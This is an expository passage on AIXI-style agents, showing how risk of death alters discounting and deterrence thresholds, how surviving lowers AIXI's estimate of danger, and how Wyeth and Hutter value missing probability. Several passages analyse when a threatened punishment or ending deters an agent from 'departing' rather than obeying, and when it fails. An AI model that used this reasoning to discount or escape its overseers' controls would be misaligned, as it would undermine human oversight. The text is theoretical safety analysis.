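If an agent discounts future rewards and may also die, its effective discount factor is the original factor multiplied by its probability of surviving each step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 10% risk of death per step, it behaves as if $\gamma$ were 0.891. For the one-off gain of 0.25 with $v = 0.5$, the risk of death raises the deterrence threshold from 0.005 to 0.061 if hell starts at the next step, and from 0.006 to 0.55 if it starts in 20 steps.

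The equivalence requires that the agent's actions don't affect its chance of survival. In that case, adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change how the policies rank, because it adds the same amount to the value of each one. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the more general case, where the chance of continuing depends on the state and the action.

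How much risk will an agent accept for a higher reward? Suppose it can get $v+g$ instead of $v$ at any step, but each time it does so it has a probability $q$ of dying before the next step. By an original calculation, it refuses if

$$q \ge \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{\gamma\,v}$$

This equals the deterrence threshold for a one-off gain with hell at the next step, so with the usual rewards an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ refuses a risk of 0.5% per step. Although the gain is available forever, the agent risks its whole future each time it takes the gain, so a more patient agent is more cautious.

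The agent may also not know how dangerous its surroundings are. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) recounts a 1998 result by the biologist Peter Sozou. The chance of survival falls geometrically if the risk per unit of time is constant and known. But if the agent is uncertain about the risk and its belief follows an exponential distribution with mean $k$, its chance of surviving until time $t$ is $1/(1+kt)$, which is the hyperbolic discount function.

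Hyperbolic discounting made the person in the earlier example plan to wait for \$110 in 31 days and then take \$100 on day 30. A person who discounts for Sozou's reason and updates on having survived would still wait on day 30. If the expected risk starts at $k = 1$ per day, 30 days of survival lower it to $1/31$, which makes the \$110 due the next day worth about \$106.60. Surviving has made this person more patient, and so easier to deter with a late punishment.

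### What survivors conclude

AIXI also treats its survival as evidence of safety. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version that scales up the percept probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each time the agent survives a risk, its belief in the risky version falls relative to its belief in the safe one. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't update its beliefs after it dies.

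Suppose every step carries a 10% risk of death, and the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that it is in this risky environment or in a safe one where it cannot die. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 44 steps, the agent is about 99% sure that it is safe and estimates its risk of dying on the next step as about 0.1%. The true risk is still 10%, and only about one agent in a hundred survives that long.

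If the true environment is computable, Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to 0 for the actions it actually takes, whether or not those actions are dangerous. (If death is certain to come eventually, no agent lives to reach the limit. But their bound on the forecasting errors also applies to histories drawn from the safe version, so an agent that keeps surviving grows ever more confident.)

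This makes death an unusual punishment for an agent that learns from experience. The agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ refuses a risk of 0.5% per step. Suppose departing kills it 10% of the time, but it initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 4% and otherwise thinks departing is safe. Its estimated risk is then 0.4%, so it departs. Each departure it survives lowers the estimate, so it keeps departing until it dies, after ten departures on average. If the punishment were ten steps of zero reward instead, the agent would survive it and give the danger a higher probability.

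An agent that never takes a risk continues to expect harm from it. In an example by Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about the cliff. It learns that it will live forever if it keeps choosing the safe action, but not that it is immortal.

A falling estimate of background risk also lengthens the agent's horizon. Suppose a young AIXI with a discount factor of 0.99 thinks it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, whatever it does. It gives up the one-off gain only if it assigns at least a 55% probability to a hell that starts 20 steps after the offence. Once it has survived long enough to put the background risk near 0, a probability of 0.6% is enough.

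### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether missing probability has anything to do with death, and they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program can stop producing output after a history that involves no danger, and another can represent the destruction of the agent's hardware as an endless series of blank percepts.

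They propose treating a silent program as one that has stopped making predictions. If 0.1 of the probability is missing, the agent knows nothing about how to divide that 0.1 among the possible continuations. Its belief is then a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing it. This gives three ways to value a policy:

- *Death.* The agent adds up the rewards it gets before the end and counts 0 afterwards.
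- *Worst case.* It values each policy under the least favourable distribution in the set and chooses the policy that does best by this standard. Mathematically, this value is a Choquet integral, a generalised average for probabilities that don't add up.
- *Normalisation.* It ignores programs that have fallen silent and scales up the probabilities given by the rest.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the first two agree if rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, the same as death.

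Their "perilous" environment shows how the methods can differ. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the environment ends before giving it. The values below use $\gamma = 0.5$, and the worst-case and normalised values for action 2 are original calculations.

| Method | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 0.67 | action 1 |
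| Worst case | 1 | 1.33 | action 2 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | action 2 |

The worst-case agent takes the risk because the lowest reward in this environment is 1. It assumes that a silent program might be followed by a reward of 1 forever, which is no worse than the reward from action 1.

Both ways of treating the gap as ignorance also remove the dependence on the reward scale. They assume that percepts continue, so adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's value by the same amount. Suppose again that obeying gives a reward of 0.5, a safe departure gives 0.75, and the threat is a program that stops producing percepts when the agent departs.

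| Method | Rewards from 0 to 1 | The same rewards minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | obeys if its belief in the threat is at least 1/3 | always departs |
| Worst case | obeys if its belief is at least 1/3 | obeys if its belief is at least 1/3 |
| Normalisation | departs unless certain of the threat | departs unless certain of the threat |

An agent that normalises can't be deterred by an ending it only suspects, because it leaves that possibility out of its calculation. False threats of death therefore don't affect it, but it also has no protection against real ones. Normalisation doesn't protect against the dogmatic prior in Leike and Hutter's original form, because the hell in that prior never stops producing percepts.

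Which method is right remains open. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst, and they suggest that a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be better. The worst-case method has a technical advantage, since under suitable conditions a program can approximate its values from below. This is not generally possible for the death method when some rewards are negative. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short introduction to the work, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and says that its implications need further study.
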